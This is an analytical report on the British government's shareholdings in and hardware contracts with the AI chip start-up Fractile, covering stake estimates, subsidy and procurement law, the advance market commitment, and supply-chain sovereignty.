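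Twelve days after the Fractile announcement, Business Quarter's *British Business Bank acquires £43m Oxford stake* (2026) reported that the Bank had also become a major shareholder in Oxford Science Enterprises, Fractile's first investor. Between them, British public bodies now have at least five financial interests in Fractile:

1. Sovereign AI's shares
2. the Bank's own shares
3. the Bank's investment through Kindred
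4. the Bank's stake in Oxford Science Enterprises
5. the UK's share of the NATO Innovation Fund.

The older investments could be more profitable. Kindred and the NATO fund bought shares in 2024, when the seed round was only $15 million, so their paper gains should be far larger than any the Series C investors can expect soon. The Bank is less likely to see such gains through its stake in Oxford Science Enterprises, which it bought recently at a price that probably reflected Fractile's new valuation.

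The Bank has to make money as well as help businesses. Over the medium term, it has traditionally aimed to earn at least what the government pays to borrow. Private venture investors want much higher returns to make up for the risk and the long wait. Because the Bank's target is modest and applies to all its investments together, it can afford to lose everything it put into Fractile if the rest of its portfolio does reasonably well.

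### How much did the two bodies put into Fractile?

EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had not disclosed how much either investor contributed, and the amounts remain undisclosed. The table shows the stake that various amounts would buy at a valuation of £5.24 billion ($7 billion).

| Amount | Stake in Fractile | Why this amount is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 0.19% | Sovereign AI's stated maximum, and the low end of the Bank's usual first investment |
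| £20 million | 0.38% | the maximum in the description that Sovereign AI's website supplies to search engines |
| £25 million | 0.48% | what the Bank put into two similar deals |
| £40 million | 0.76% | the high end of the Bank's usual first investment |
| £75 million | 1.43% | the Bank's usual limit for one company over time |
| £100 million | 1.91% | for scale |
| £200 million | 3.81% | the least that "hundreds of millions" could mean |

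The Bank's two similar deals are the best guide to its share. UK Private Capital (2026) reports that the Bank invested £25 million in the self-driving car company Wayve's $1.2 billion round and another £25 million in Kraken's $1 billion separation from Octopus Energy. If the Bank also invested £25 million in Fractile and Sovereign AI invested £10 million to £20 million, together they supplied 6% to 8% of the round and own about 0.7% to 0.9% of the company. This is a guess based on their past deals, and either could have made an exception for Fractile.

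Some of the Bank's contribution to Fractile may not be public money. In the Wayve deal, £8 million of the £25 million came from a fund the Bank runs for pension schemes, according to the British Business Bank's *Three UK pension funds invest into UK venture capital*. If the Fractile investment was split the same way, the Bank would have put in about £17 million of its own money.

The Telegraph's figure of hundreds of millions for Sovereign AI alone is far outside this range. Even £200 million would be more than a third of the fund's total money and 37% of the round. It would probably have made the British government the largest investor in a round led by four American firms. The most likely explanation is that someone confused the fund's contribution with the size of the whole round.

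### What does "market terms" mean in law?

Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public body gives a subsidy when it uses public resources to give particular businesses an economic advantage that could affect competition, investment or trade. A business gets no such advantage if it could reasonably have expected the same terms from the market, a test lawyers call the commercial market operator principle.

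The easiest way to pass this test is to buy the same shares as private investors, at the same time and price, in a round where they are risking a lot of their own money. Fractile's Series C seems to fit, since American firms led it and private investors very likely supplied most of the money.

Suppose those firms paid £100 a share. If Sovereign AI also paid £100, there was no subsidy, because Fractile could have got the same terms from the market. If Sovereign AI paid £150 for the same shares, the extra £50 would probably count as a subsidy. There would probably also be a subsidy if everyone paid £100 but the private investors got preferred shares and the state got ordinary ones, which are worth less.

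Free computing time is harder to defend as a market transaction because no commercial supplier gives away that much. If renting a comparable GPU cost £2 an hour, a full million hours would be worth £2 million. The government would normally have to treat this help as a subsidy, even if it bought the same company's shares on market terms.

Subsidies come with more disclosure than investments on market terms. Before giving one, a public body must check it against legal principles, including whether it is proportionate and would change what the company does. The body must then list most subsidies above £100,000 in a public database, and competitors can challenge them before a tribunal. None of this applies to an investment on market terms, which may be one reason the government hasn't had to reveal how much it spent on Fractile.

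The size of the stakes may still become public. A private British company must file a statement at Companies House at least once a year and keep the register's list of its shareholders up to date. Fractile's next full list should show how many shares the two public investors own, if they hold them under recognisable names. Anyone could then estimate what they paid.

### What rights do the public investors have?

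A 1% shareholder has very little power under British company law. A shareholder needs 5% of the votes to demand a general meeting, and more than 25% to block a special resolution, such as a change to the company's constitution. Even the smallest shareholder can receive the annual accounts, vote, and go to court if the company's conduct unfairly harms the shareholder's interests.

Investors in start-ups get most of their rights by contract instead. Lead investors usually get board seats and vetoes over decisions such as selling the company, but smaller ones may get regular financial information and the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage stake. Some companies give even these rights only to investors above a certain size.

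Some decisions may also need the approval of the Series C investors as a group. If the two public bodies invested £50 million between them, they would hold about 9% of that group's votes, so they could influence only a close vote.

Sharing information with Sovereign AI could be delicate for Fractile, because Sovereign AI also owns part of Olix, a competitor. A shareholder with full access might see Fractile's technical progress, costs and potential customers. Venture funds that back competitors usually assign different people to each company or accept less information. Sovereign AI may find it difficult to assign separate people because its team is small.

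The government may lack the right that matters most for its aims, the right to keep its shares when other investors want to sell the company. Start-up investors commonly sign a drag-along clause, which forces small shareholders to sell if a large enough majority accepts an offer for the company. If Fractile has one, and its main investors accepted an offer from an American company, the state would have to sell its shares too.

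A government can protect its interests in a company with a golden share, which lets it veto particular changes. The UK has one in BAE Systems, the defence company, and another in Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for the country's nuclear submarines. Neither the government nor Fractile appears to have disclosed a golden share or other veto, a board seat, or a promise to keep the company in Britain. Fractile's private investors might well have objected to a golden share, since it could put off buyers and lower the company's price.

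Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review takeovers of companies with sensitive technology, and block them if necessary to protect national security, whether or not the government owns shares. The unit that handles these reviews moved to the business department in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office. If a foreign company tried to buy Fractile, this law would give the government far more control over the outcome than a 1% stake would.

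## What does the government's promise to buy the chips add?

On 6 December 2026, less than a month after announcing its investment in Fractile, the government said it would also buy the company's hardware. Fractile, Olix and a third British company, Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million in total, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Their hardware will go into a new supercomputer for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded computers that British researchers use for AI.

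An equal share of the contracts would be about £49 million, probably more than the two public investors paid for their Fractile shares. That is still small for a company that has just raised £539 million, so the contract may matter more as a test of the chips. Researchers outside Fractile will run their own work on them and can find out how fast they really are.

### The AI Hardware Plan

The purchase comes from DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 8 June. The plan has four parts:

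| Part | Money | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | £120 million | grants, prototypes and a testing lab |
| Skills | £80 million | bursaries, doctoral training, work in schools |
| Procurement | £750 million | a supercomputer that mixes several kinds of chip |
| Investment | up to £150 million | the British Business Bank's commitment to the Playground Global fund |

These figures add up to the £1.1 billion in the headlines. The total therefore seems to include the Playground money, which was not yet certain in June, and to leave out Sovereign AI's £500 million. Only £45 million of the skills money was new.

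The supercomputer accounts for more than two-thirds of the plan, but much of its budget won't go to new chip companies. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine, sets aside £150 million for the advance market commitment (AMC) and £250 million for a later purchase of specialised chips. The other £350 million is for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and related costs.

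DSIT describes its approach as a four-stage pipeline. Companies develop a technology with the help of grants, demonstrate it on realistic work, deploy it with public bodies as early customers, and then scale up with money from investors and export finance. Fractile departed from this order by raising $720 million to scale up before it had publicly demonstrated a chip.

The government's press release for the plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, says the global AI chip market should reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. A 5% share would earn Britain $50 billion, but this is more of an aspiration than a target, and the plan itself doesn't mention it.

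The press release gives no source for its $1 trillion figure for the AI chip market. The plan cites a forecast of the same size by the consultancy McKinsey for the whole semiconductor industry in 2030, so someone may have confused the two markets. But McKinsey made that forecast in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the AI chip market could plausibly reach $1 trillion on its own if it keeps growing at the 30% a year that the plan cites.

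The 5% share is harder to believe. It would be worth about £37 billion, while the British semiconductor sector had revenue of £10.6 billion in 2024/25. On the same day as the plan, DSIT published a study with a forecast of about £14 billion for the sector in 2030, or £17 billion if growth is high. To reach the 5% share, Britain would need more than twice that higher figure from AI chips alone.

### How an advance market commitment works

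An AMC is a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided that it meets a technical specification agreed in advance. It is meant for products that companies could develop but won't, because they doubt that anyone will buy them. A company will normally go ahead if:

chance of success × profit on sales if it succeeds > cost of development

Suppose a chip costs £60 million to develop and has a 40% chance of working. If it works, the company expects to make £100 million of profit from private customers. The expected profit is £40 million, which is less than the development cost, so the company drops the idea.

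Now the government promises to buy £120 million of the chips, which cost £40 million to make. That adds £80 million of profit if the chip works. The expected profit rises to £72 million (40% of £180 million), and the company goes ahead. If the chip fails, the government pays nothing.

A grant of a little over £20 million would also have changed the company's decision. It would have cost the government less than the advance market commitment (AMC), which is expected to cost £48 million, but the government would have received no chips in return and would have lost the money if the project failed. The AMC also gives the company a stronger reason to finish the project.

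The promise has to be binding because the company must pay to develop the chip before it can sell any. Once the chip exists, a buyer without a contract could offer a much lower price, and a company that expects this won't start development.

An AMC achieves little if private sales alone would justify developing the chip. If the company in the example expected £200 million of profit from private customers, it would develop the chip without help. Fractile is probably in this position now. When the government first offered £100 million, in November 2025, Fractile had raised only about £30 million, and the prospect of a public order could have made a real difference. By the time the government awarded the contracts, Fractile had its Series C money and a reported agreement with Anthropic worth almost four times an equal share of the AMC.

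### What happened with vaccines?

The best-known AMC was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many young children in poor countries. In 2007 five governments, including Britain's, and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers received about $7 a dose for an initial share of their supply. In return, they agreed to sell the rest for no more than $3.50. GSK and Pfizer signed the first supply agreements in 2010.

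The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in 2020. By then the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccine also spread through poor countries faster than the vaccine against rotavirus, which had no AMC. This is encouraging, but a comparison with just one other vaccine isn't enough to establish how much of the success came from the AMC.

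The first pneumococcal vaccines to qualify were already far along in development when the AMC began, so it did more to get factories built than to get vaccines invented. The economists stressed that an AMC for a nearly finished product should make companies commit to supplying enough of it.

Fractile needs a memory manufacturer to commit factory space too, but a £49 million order is unlikely to persuade one during a shortage.

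The British government modelled its chip scheme on the way it had bought COVID vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, a news story from November 2025. During the pandemic, Britain ordered vaccines from several named developers before it knew which ones would work. The December contracts resemble those orders more than they resemble the pneumococcal scheme.

### From £100 million to three contracts

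Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out the original offer to a House of Lords committee in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025). The government would act as a "first customer" and spend up to £100 million, subject to due diligence, on AI chips for public supercomputers. It would buy them once companies reached a performance benchmark. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) records a minister describing the offer in much the same way in March 2026.

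In June, DSIT raised the sum to £150 million and said it would award the money "this summer". The government announced the winners in December. The contracts total £3.2 million less than the budget, and the official documents do not explain the difference, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

The announcement also didn't say how much each company would get or when it must deliver. The only relevant date is early 2028, when DSIT expects the first phase of the supercomputer to go live with the AMC hardware in it. Fractile plans to launch its chip in 2027, so it has some spare time, but fixing one serious design fault could use all of it.

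The building might not be ready either. At the end of July DSIT was still asking organisations whether they could host the machine, which will need up to 10 megawatts of power in its first phase. DSIT said it would consider hosts with a credible plan to get their security certificates by December 2028, well after the first phase is supposed to start.

The government does not appear to have published the performance benchmark. In June it said only that the hardware must outperform the current state of the art. The result could depend on the measure used, since a chip could be faster than Nvidia's for one user but have lower total output or cost more. It could also depend on the date of the comparison. If the contracts compare Fractile's chip with the best of 2026, it could pass in 2028 and still be slower than what Nvidia sells by then. Fractile could also meet every goal it set itself and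 still fail if the comparison is with the best chip available on delivery and Nvidia's chips have improved more than expected.

It is also unclear what happens if a chip fails. If the government pays only for working systems, the companies bear the financial risk, but the taxpayer is left with an incomplete supercomputer. If the government pays in instalments while the companies develop their hardware, it could lose some of the money. Instalments would make little difference to Fractile, which has plenty of cash, but could be very useful to a smaller company.

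### Does it matter that the contracts name the companies?

With an open promise, any company that meets the standard can claim the money, even one that nobody has heard of yet. The government doesn't have to guess who will succeed.

However, an open promise is worth less to each company, because a rival might produce a working chip first and use up the budget. Suppose the company in the earlier example thinks it has only an even chance of getting the government's order if its chip works. The order then adds £40 million, instead of £80 million, to the profit the company can expect from a working chip. Its expected profit falls to £56 million, which is less than the £60 million development cost, so it drops the project again.

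A contract with a named company removes that doubt, but the government has to choose before it can test the finished products, and the companies it doesn't choose have less reason to compete. Choosing three companies with different technologies limits the damage from a bad guess. If each had a 50% chance of success and the chances were independent, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeded.

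Other companies could still win the £250 million that DSIT planned to spend on specialised chips for the second phase, due in 2029/30. The plan also mentions the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, a multi-billion-pound scheme for buying cloud computing, as a way for British hardware companies to sell to the government on a larger scale. If the first chips work well, these later purchases could be worth much more to Fractile than the AMC.

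The European Union is taking a more cautious approach. Chips JU, its semiconductor partnership, plans an open competition that would give up to 10 projects as much as €1 million each and test them against each other on a common platform. A group of buyers, with €70 million of EU funding, would then buy only systems that had passed. This protects the buyers from most of the technical risk. But a start-up can't use a possible order to raise money as it can a signed contract, and raising money is often the hardest part of developing a chip.

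### How did the government choose them?

In June the government said British firms were "well placed to compete" for the AMC money. All three winners are British, but it is unclear how many companies applied or whether any were foreign.

The public may learn more if the usual rules apply to the purchase. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a public body must normally publish notices about its purchases, and the contract itself if it is worth more than £5 million. But the Act has an exemption for national security. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, central government departments must now consider this exemption before making high-value purchases in four sectors, including AI. The *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* says they should decide case by case.

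UKRI, the main public funder of research, recently used this exemption for the hardware of a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh and abandoned the tender it had planned. Nothing published seems to show whether the AMC also used it. If it did, the benchmark and the penalties for failure may stay secret.

### Will the contracts create 450 jobs?

The government says its support will create more than 450 jobs. Dividing £146.8 million by 450 gives about £326,000 per job, but this isn't really the cost of a job because the government is also supposed to get computers for the money.

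It is unclear whether the 450 jobs include training places. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, promised the jobs "as well as" graduate schemes, apprenticeships and T-level placements (work experience for teenagers taking technical qualifications), but EconoTimes reports that the 450 includes them. The announcement didn't divide the jobs among the companies.

If the 450 jobs include posts that Fractile was going to fill anyway as part of its Bristol expansion, the contracts will create fewer jobs than the government says. The contracts could have a larger effect on hiring at Lumai or Olix, if either is hiring because of the order.

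### What are Olix and Lumai building?

James Dacombe's company, Olix, plans to divide each job among several specialised chips. This could help because reading a prompt and writing an answer place different demands on a chip. The risk is that Olix has to get several chips and the links between them working, whereas Fractile's design seems to depend mainly on one chip.

Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out that calculates with light, will supply its Iris servers to the AIRR. In a typical optical processor, the brightness of each light beam represents a number in the input. The beams pass through a grid of tiny filters. The fraction of light each filter lets through represents one of the model's weights, so the filter multiplies the input number by that weight. Lenses then bring the beams together on detectors, where their combined brightness gives the sum of the products. Lumai does this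 in three dimensions, so a great many multiplications happen at once.

Light can do this arithmetic with very little energy, but converting data from electronic form into light and back uses energy and can introduce small errors. The weights still have to come from ordinary electronic memory, so an optical processor doesn't remove the bottleneck that Fractile is working on. It will probably be most useful for reading prompts or serving many users together, when each weight is used many times.

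The supercomputer could benefit from these differences. DSIT wants software that can split a job among several kinds of hardware, so Lumai's servers might process a long prompt and Fractile's chips might generate the answer. That would be a harder test of Fractile's software than running a model on its chips alone.

### Where can the companies test their hardware?

New hardware companies have trouble proving that their chips work, because customers with large data centres don't want to install something unproven. The Scaling Inference Lab is supposed to help. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gave Fractile an award in 2024, set the lab up with £50 million, and an organisation called CommonAI runs it. The AI Hardware Plan adds at least £20 million so that more companies can build larger systems there and test them on realistic work.

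The lab will deploy Lumai's optical technology, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. Oriole Networks, a London company that uses light to carry data between chips, is already working there with AMD.

Fractile could use the lab to run its first chips before it has to deliver to the AIRR. DSIT intends the lab to show new hardware to big AI developers and cloud companies, so good results there might also bring in private orders. There seems to be no public sign yet that Fractile has tested anything at the lab.

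### What survived the change of government?

Capacity's *UK government commits £400m to AI chip purchases in sovereign compute push* (2026) reports that Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, unveiled the plan. By the end of July Andy Burnham had replaced him and broken up DSIT. The government's website now labels DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". Such a label can mean that the new ministers don't feel bound by a policy.

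The AMC survived, late but with 98% of its budget. It helped that Labour stayed in power and Narayan kept the AI brief. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to him, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), shows that he now attends Cabinet. The supercomputer is also still going ahead, and Sovereign AI got more money in the October Budget. The later £250 million purchase is less secure, because ministers have not yet signed contracts for it and could cut it without breaking a promise to any particular company.

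The government's reasons have shifted as well. In June, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, talked mostly about power and control, and said that countries that controlled AI hardware would "hold the keys to the future". In December, Reynolds put jobs first and presented the contracts as part of a drive to reindustrialise Britain. This could affect how the government judges the result. If Fractile employed hundreds of people in Bristol but made slow chips, it would partly achieve what Reynolds wanted but fail by Kendall's standard.

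### Can the state be both shareholder and customer?

The government now owns shares in Fractile and Olix, two of the three companies it is buying from. It planned to be both investor and customer. In a written answer to Parliament in June, Narayan listed "procurement pathways" among what Sovereign AI offers, alongside equity investment and computing time. Combining them makes sense because a start-up with a public investor and a public customer is more likely to survive long enough to deliver.

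The government has little financial incentive to buy from Fractile just to raise the value of its own shares. Even if the contract made the company worth £49 million more, a 1% stake would gain only £490,000. Lumai also won a contract, and the announcement didn't mention any Sovereign AI investment in it, which is weak evidence that the government did not simply favour companies it partly owned.

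Fear of political embarrassment is probably more likely to sway officials than the prospect of profit. Suppose Fractile delivers in 2028 and its chips are slower than it promised. Officials could reject them, but other customers would notice, and this would damage a company that ministers have repeatedly praised and that the state partly owns. Officials would therefore be under pressure to accept the chips, perhaps by interpreting the benchmark generously. If the benchmark were secret, no outsider could tell.

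The usual procurement rules require public bodies to look for conflicts of interest and stop them from giving any supplier an unfair advantage, but these duties may not apply to a contract under the national security exemption. The government doesn't appear to have announced any extra safeguards for companies in which it is both a shareholder and a customer. In a written answer to an MP's question about value for money in May, Narayan promised "robust monitoring and evaluation" of Sovereign AI. That promise covers the fund's results, but not whether officials judge its companies' hardware fairly.

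The government could deal with most of the problem by publishing the benchmark before the chips arrive and the results afterwards. Independent testing would also help. The Scaling Inference Lab has the right equipment, but it isn't an ideal choice, because ARIA has funded Fractile and, under the plan, Sovereign AI would work with the lab to prepare companies for the AIRR. A public benchmark such as InferenceX would be more convincing, and Fractile's other potential customers could use the results too.

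## Would a successful Fractile make Britain less dependent on foreign suppliers?

If Fractile succeeds, Britain will have a chip designer of its own to buy from, but foreign factories will still make the chips. The Cabinet Office claimed more than Fractile's plans can deliver when it said the investment would reduce "dependence on fragile overseas supply chains".

Being dependent on foreign suppliers can mean at least four different things:

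- Foreign companies design the chips.
- Foreign factories make them.
- Foreign shareholders own the company.
- Foreign companies or governments control the machines that run British services.

Some of these would hurt much faster than others. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips tomorrow, the ones already in British data centres would keep working for years, and the damage would come from being unable to add or replace any. If a foreign company switched off a service that hospitals relied on, the hospitals would notice the same day.

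The government wants Britain to have "strategic leverage" by being very good at a few parts of the supply chain that other countries need. In the AI Hardware Plan, DSIT said it would not try to "replicate every part of global supply chains". *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a similar argument at London Tech Week in June. He said sovereignty meant having enough leverage to make one's own choices about the technologies that matter.

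This is a more realistic aim than an independent supply chain. TrendForce reported in 2025 that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants the US to make 40% of the world's chips, which could take $500 billion of investment. Britain's whole AI Hardware Plan is worth £1.1 billion.

### Who designs the chip?

Fractile would help most with chip design. Its teams in London and Bristol were preparing the test chips in early 2025, according to Flaherty. The company also has bases in San Francisco and Taiwan, BusinessCloud reports, and in May it was hiring in all four places. It has not said how many people work in each, so it is unclear how much of the design work now happens abroad.

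A British chip designer could be especially useful to the armed forces. DSIT notes that some defence systems need technology under strict national control. Officials could ask to inspect Fractile's design for security flaws, which would be much harder to arrange with Nvidia.

A successful Fractile would also give British buyers some protection if the US restricted exports of American AI chips. The protection would be incomplete, because US export rules can also cover foreign products that contain American technology or are made with it. *DRAM Product Engineer* (2026), Fractile's advert for a job in Bristol, says the company's work involves technologies subject to British, American and other export controls.

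### Who makes it?

Fractile has named hardly any of its suppliers. The table shows the main steps in making a stacked-DRAM chip and what is known about Fractile's arrangements for each.

| Step | Leading companies | Main locations | Fractile's arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | US | not disclosed |
| Ready-made processor designs | Arm, Andes | UK, Taiwan | licence from Andes in 2024 |
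| Making the logic die | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, US | not disclosed |
| Making the DRAM die | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, US | not disclosed |
| Bonding the dies | TSMC, PSMC | Taiwan | not disclosed |
| Packaging | ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, South Korea | contractors in Taiwan |
| Circuit boards | many | East Asia | "offshore manufacturing" |
| Complete systems | many | East Asia, North America | assembly planned in Bristol |

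Fractile depends on foreign suppliers even before its chips reach a factory. Engineers need software to lay out billions of transistors, and three companies sell most of it. The US government stopped them from selling it to China in May 2025, then lifted the ban that July. Fractile also licensed a processor design from Andes, a Taiwanese company, in October 2024, according to RISC-V International's *Fractile Licenses Andes Technology’s RISC-V Vector Processor* (2024). The licence was for Fractile's earlier in-memory design, and Fractile may or may not still use the Andes processor.

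Bonding DRAM to logic requires close cooperation between the software supplier and the factory. Synopsys' *Upgrading 3DIC Packaging for Faster AI Inference with PSMC* describes one such partnership, with the Taiwanese foundry PSMC, which bonds whole wafers together before cutting them into chips. PSMC expects the joint system to save designers one or two months.

The best evidence about Fractile's supply chain comes from its job adverts. Fractile advertised for a *Senior Silicon Substrate & Packaging Manufacturing Engineer* to run package assembly in Taiwan, from the first chips through to high-volume production. The engineer would manage outside assembly contractors and the suppliers of substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the computer. In August, Fractile listed wafer stacking and work with "Far East suppliers and manufacturing partners" as useful experience in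 its advert for a *Product & Yield Engineer (Data-focused)* (2026).

The boards that hold the chips will apparently also come from abroad, since the July advert refers to testing them for "offshore manufacturing". The new Bristol site would then put imported boards into finished systems. This skilled work would create jobs, but it couldn't continue for long without the imports.

### Does avoiding HBM make the supply safer?

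Fractile stacks its own DRAM, so it doesn't have to compete with Nvidia for HBM, which only three companies make. It may also avoid a shortage of the packaging that joins HBM to a processor through an interposer. TSMC's version of this packaging has been in short supply since 2023, according to the research firm TrendForce, quoted by Lapedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*. TrendForce expects the shortage to start easing slightly by 2027.

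But Fractile still needs DRAM, which is also scarce. TechInsights' *Fabs Unpacked* predicts that memory prices will stay high for the rest of the decade.

Stacked DRAM might at least widen the choice of suppliers. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes a Taiwanese company that designs DRAM to be bonded directly to a processor and expects to ship it in 2027. TSMC is reportedly also working with Winbond, another of Taiwan's smaller memory makers (FXStreet, *TSMC is trying to fix AI's memory bottleneck*, 2026). A start-up may get attention more easily from companies like these than from Samsung.

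The smaller makers may not have spare capacity for long, though. TrendForce reports that Micron has bought one of PSMC's factories and that the two companies plan to use another PSMC site for work on HBM.

In one way, stacking could make Fractile more dependent on its memory supplier. HBM follows an industry standard, so a chip company can buy it from more than one manufacturer. A custom DRAM die has to match the logic die's connections exactly. If the DRAM manufacturer raised prices or had a fire, Fractile would probably have to pay another manufacturer to develop a new die, which could easily take more than a year.

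A stacked chip could also concentrate the risk in Taiwan, since its logic, memory, bonding and packaging might all come from there, whereas South Korean companies make most HBM. FXStreet presents having these suppliers close together as an advantage. It probably is one for engineers, but it would leave a British buyer more exposed to an earthquake or a Chinese blockade.

The government could reduce these risks fairly cheaply for its own machines. For example, it could buy spare chips along with the ones it has ordered for the AIRR. It could also help Fractile adapt its design for a second foundry in another country. DSIT's plan includes a "trusted network" of foreign and domestic manufacturers that might help with this, but it doesn't list the companies that would be in it.

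### Can Fractile be kept British?

American firms led Fractile's last two funding rounds, but the reported figures imply that all the investors in those rounds together bought only about 26% to 30% of the company. Goodwin, his staff and the earlier investors probably still own the majority. However, venture investors eventually want to sell, and few British buyers could afford a company worth $7 billion.

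The state's small stake gives it little say over a sale, so its main protection is the National Security and Investment Act 2021. It works roughly like this:

1. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain sensitive work, including some kinds of AI and computing hardware. If it completes the purchase without approval, the deal is legally void.
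2. Ministers have 30 working days to decide whether to investigate. An investigation can take another 30 working days, and they can extend it by 45.
3. They can then approve the deal, attach conditions or block it.

Ministers can also review smaller purchases that give an investor real influence, and sales of assets such as chip designs. In 2022 they stopped a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, a Bristol firm that makes chip-design software. The same year they ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport. The American company Vishay bought it, and DSIT's plan lists Vishay's British manufacturing among the country's strengths.

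Ministers would therefore almost certainly stop a Chinese company from buying Fractile, but would find it much harder to justify blocking an American one. The Act is only about national security, so they can't use it just to protect jobs or keep profits in Britain. It also doesn't stop a British company from hiring abroad. If Fractile sold shares on the New York stock exchange and no single investor took a large stake, the Act might not apply.

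Fractile's promise in February to spend £100 million in Britain offers only limited reassurance. The company called it proof of its long-term commitment to building hardware in the country, according to City AM's *Fractile pledges £100m UK expansion amid AI chip push*. But nothing published suggests the pledge is legally binding, and a new owner could probably drop it. The sum is also only about 14% of the roughly £700 million Fractile has raised since. Much of the rest will probably go to foreign manufacturers, because they will make the chips.

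American money may also affect who can run a British chip company. Two of Pratty's sources linked co-founder Song Yuhang's departure in 2024 to his time at a Chinese university with military ties. City AM's *China ties force co-founder exit at UK AI startup Fractile* identified the university as Beihang. Fractile gave other reasons for his departure, and nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. Suki Fuller, who advises start-ups, told City AM that US funding is effectively "off the table" for companies with founders from such universities.

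### What happened to Arm and Graphcore?

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought Arm in 2016 for £24.3 billion. It made legally binding promises to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British workforce within five years. The promises expired in September 2021. Six months later, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the US.

Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank in 2020 but gave up in early 2022, after regulators in several countries objected. Arm then listed its shares in New York in 2023, although British ministers had lobbied for London. Arm's headquarters are still in Cambridge, and DSIT still treats it as the country's leading chip company. Foreign ownership has reduced Britain's influence over the company and its share of the profits, but Arm still does design work in the country.

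Graphcore is a closer comparison. It also designed AI chips in Bristol, and it used large amounts of SRAM to avoid the memory bottleneck. Investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2022 it earned only $2.7 million in revenue and lost about $205 million. SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, which was less than investors had put in. Graphcore kept its name and its Bristol headquarters.

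Long before SoftBank bought Graphcore, the company's main problem was that too few customers wanted its chips. It failed to win over the British government, which chose Nvidia's chips for Isambard-AI, a £225 million publicly funded supercomputer in Graphcore's home city. That may well have been the right choice for researchers, who already had software for Nvidia's hardware. But Graphcore's history suggests that orders could do more than a small shareholding to keep Fractile independent, provided its chips are good enough to win further orders.

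Some of Graphcore's expertise survived. The Next Web (2026) reports that Fractile has hired engineers from Graphcore, as well as from Nvidia and Imagination Technologies, another British chip designer. If Fractile failed or a foreign company bought it, some of its engineers might likewise build the next British chip company.

### Who would control the machines?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer, and British companies that had started building on them lost access overnight. Hazell, who works at the centre that runs Isambard-AI, calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event".

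It is a good argument for British AI models, but not for British AI chips. Anthropic controls the weights of its models, so it could have switched the models off just as easily if they had been running on Fractile's hardware in Bristol.

To be safe from an order like that, a British organisation needs a model it can run itself, on computers that it or another British organisation controls, though the chips can be American. Isambard-AI runs on 5,400 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, but the University of Bristol operates it, and the government and its research funder, UKRI, allocate most of its computing time. If relations with the US broke down, Nvidia could refuse to supply updates, repairs and new chips, but the machine should keep running for some time.

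Hazell mentions that Cosine, a company backed by Sovereign AI, is training a coding model with advice from BT, Lloyds, BAE Systems and other British institutions. This project addresses the problem more directly, and Fractile's chips could make such a model cheaper or faster to run. That would help if British organisations rent American models because they cost less, but many probably rent them because they are better.

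Most of Fractile's first chips may not be under British control. Anthropic's reported order is probably much larger than the government's, and Anthropic can presumably put its chips in whatever country it likes. If the government wants British services to get Fractile's chips during a shortage, it would need a contract that gives those services priority, because its 1% stake doesn't.

### Does good design bring bargaining power?

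The best argument that it would comes from the United States. Lutnick said that Taiwan makes 95% of the chips America depends on, yet the US has more power over AI chips than any other country. Nvidia owns no chip factories, but it designs the AI chips most in demand, and because it is American, the US government can decide which countries get them.

Britain could in theory do something similar on a smaller scale. If the leading AI companies came to rely on Fractile, the government could control exports of its chips and designs. It would rarely need to use this power, because knowing about it might make other governments more careful about cutting Britain off. The Netherlands has this kind of influence because of ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. ASML relies heavily on German and American parts, so a country can have leverage without controlling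 the whole supply chain.

Huawei's experience is the best argument that a successful Fractile would still leave Britain dependent on foreign suppliers. The Chinese company designed some of the world's best smartphone chips, and TSMC made them. In 2020 the US banned foundries that used American technology from making Huawei's designs without a licence. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the next year. Huawei could still design advanced chips, but it had no foundry to make the most advanced ones. The US is far less likely to do this to a British company, but Fractile would be just as exposed if it did.

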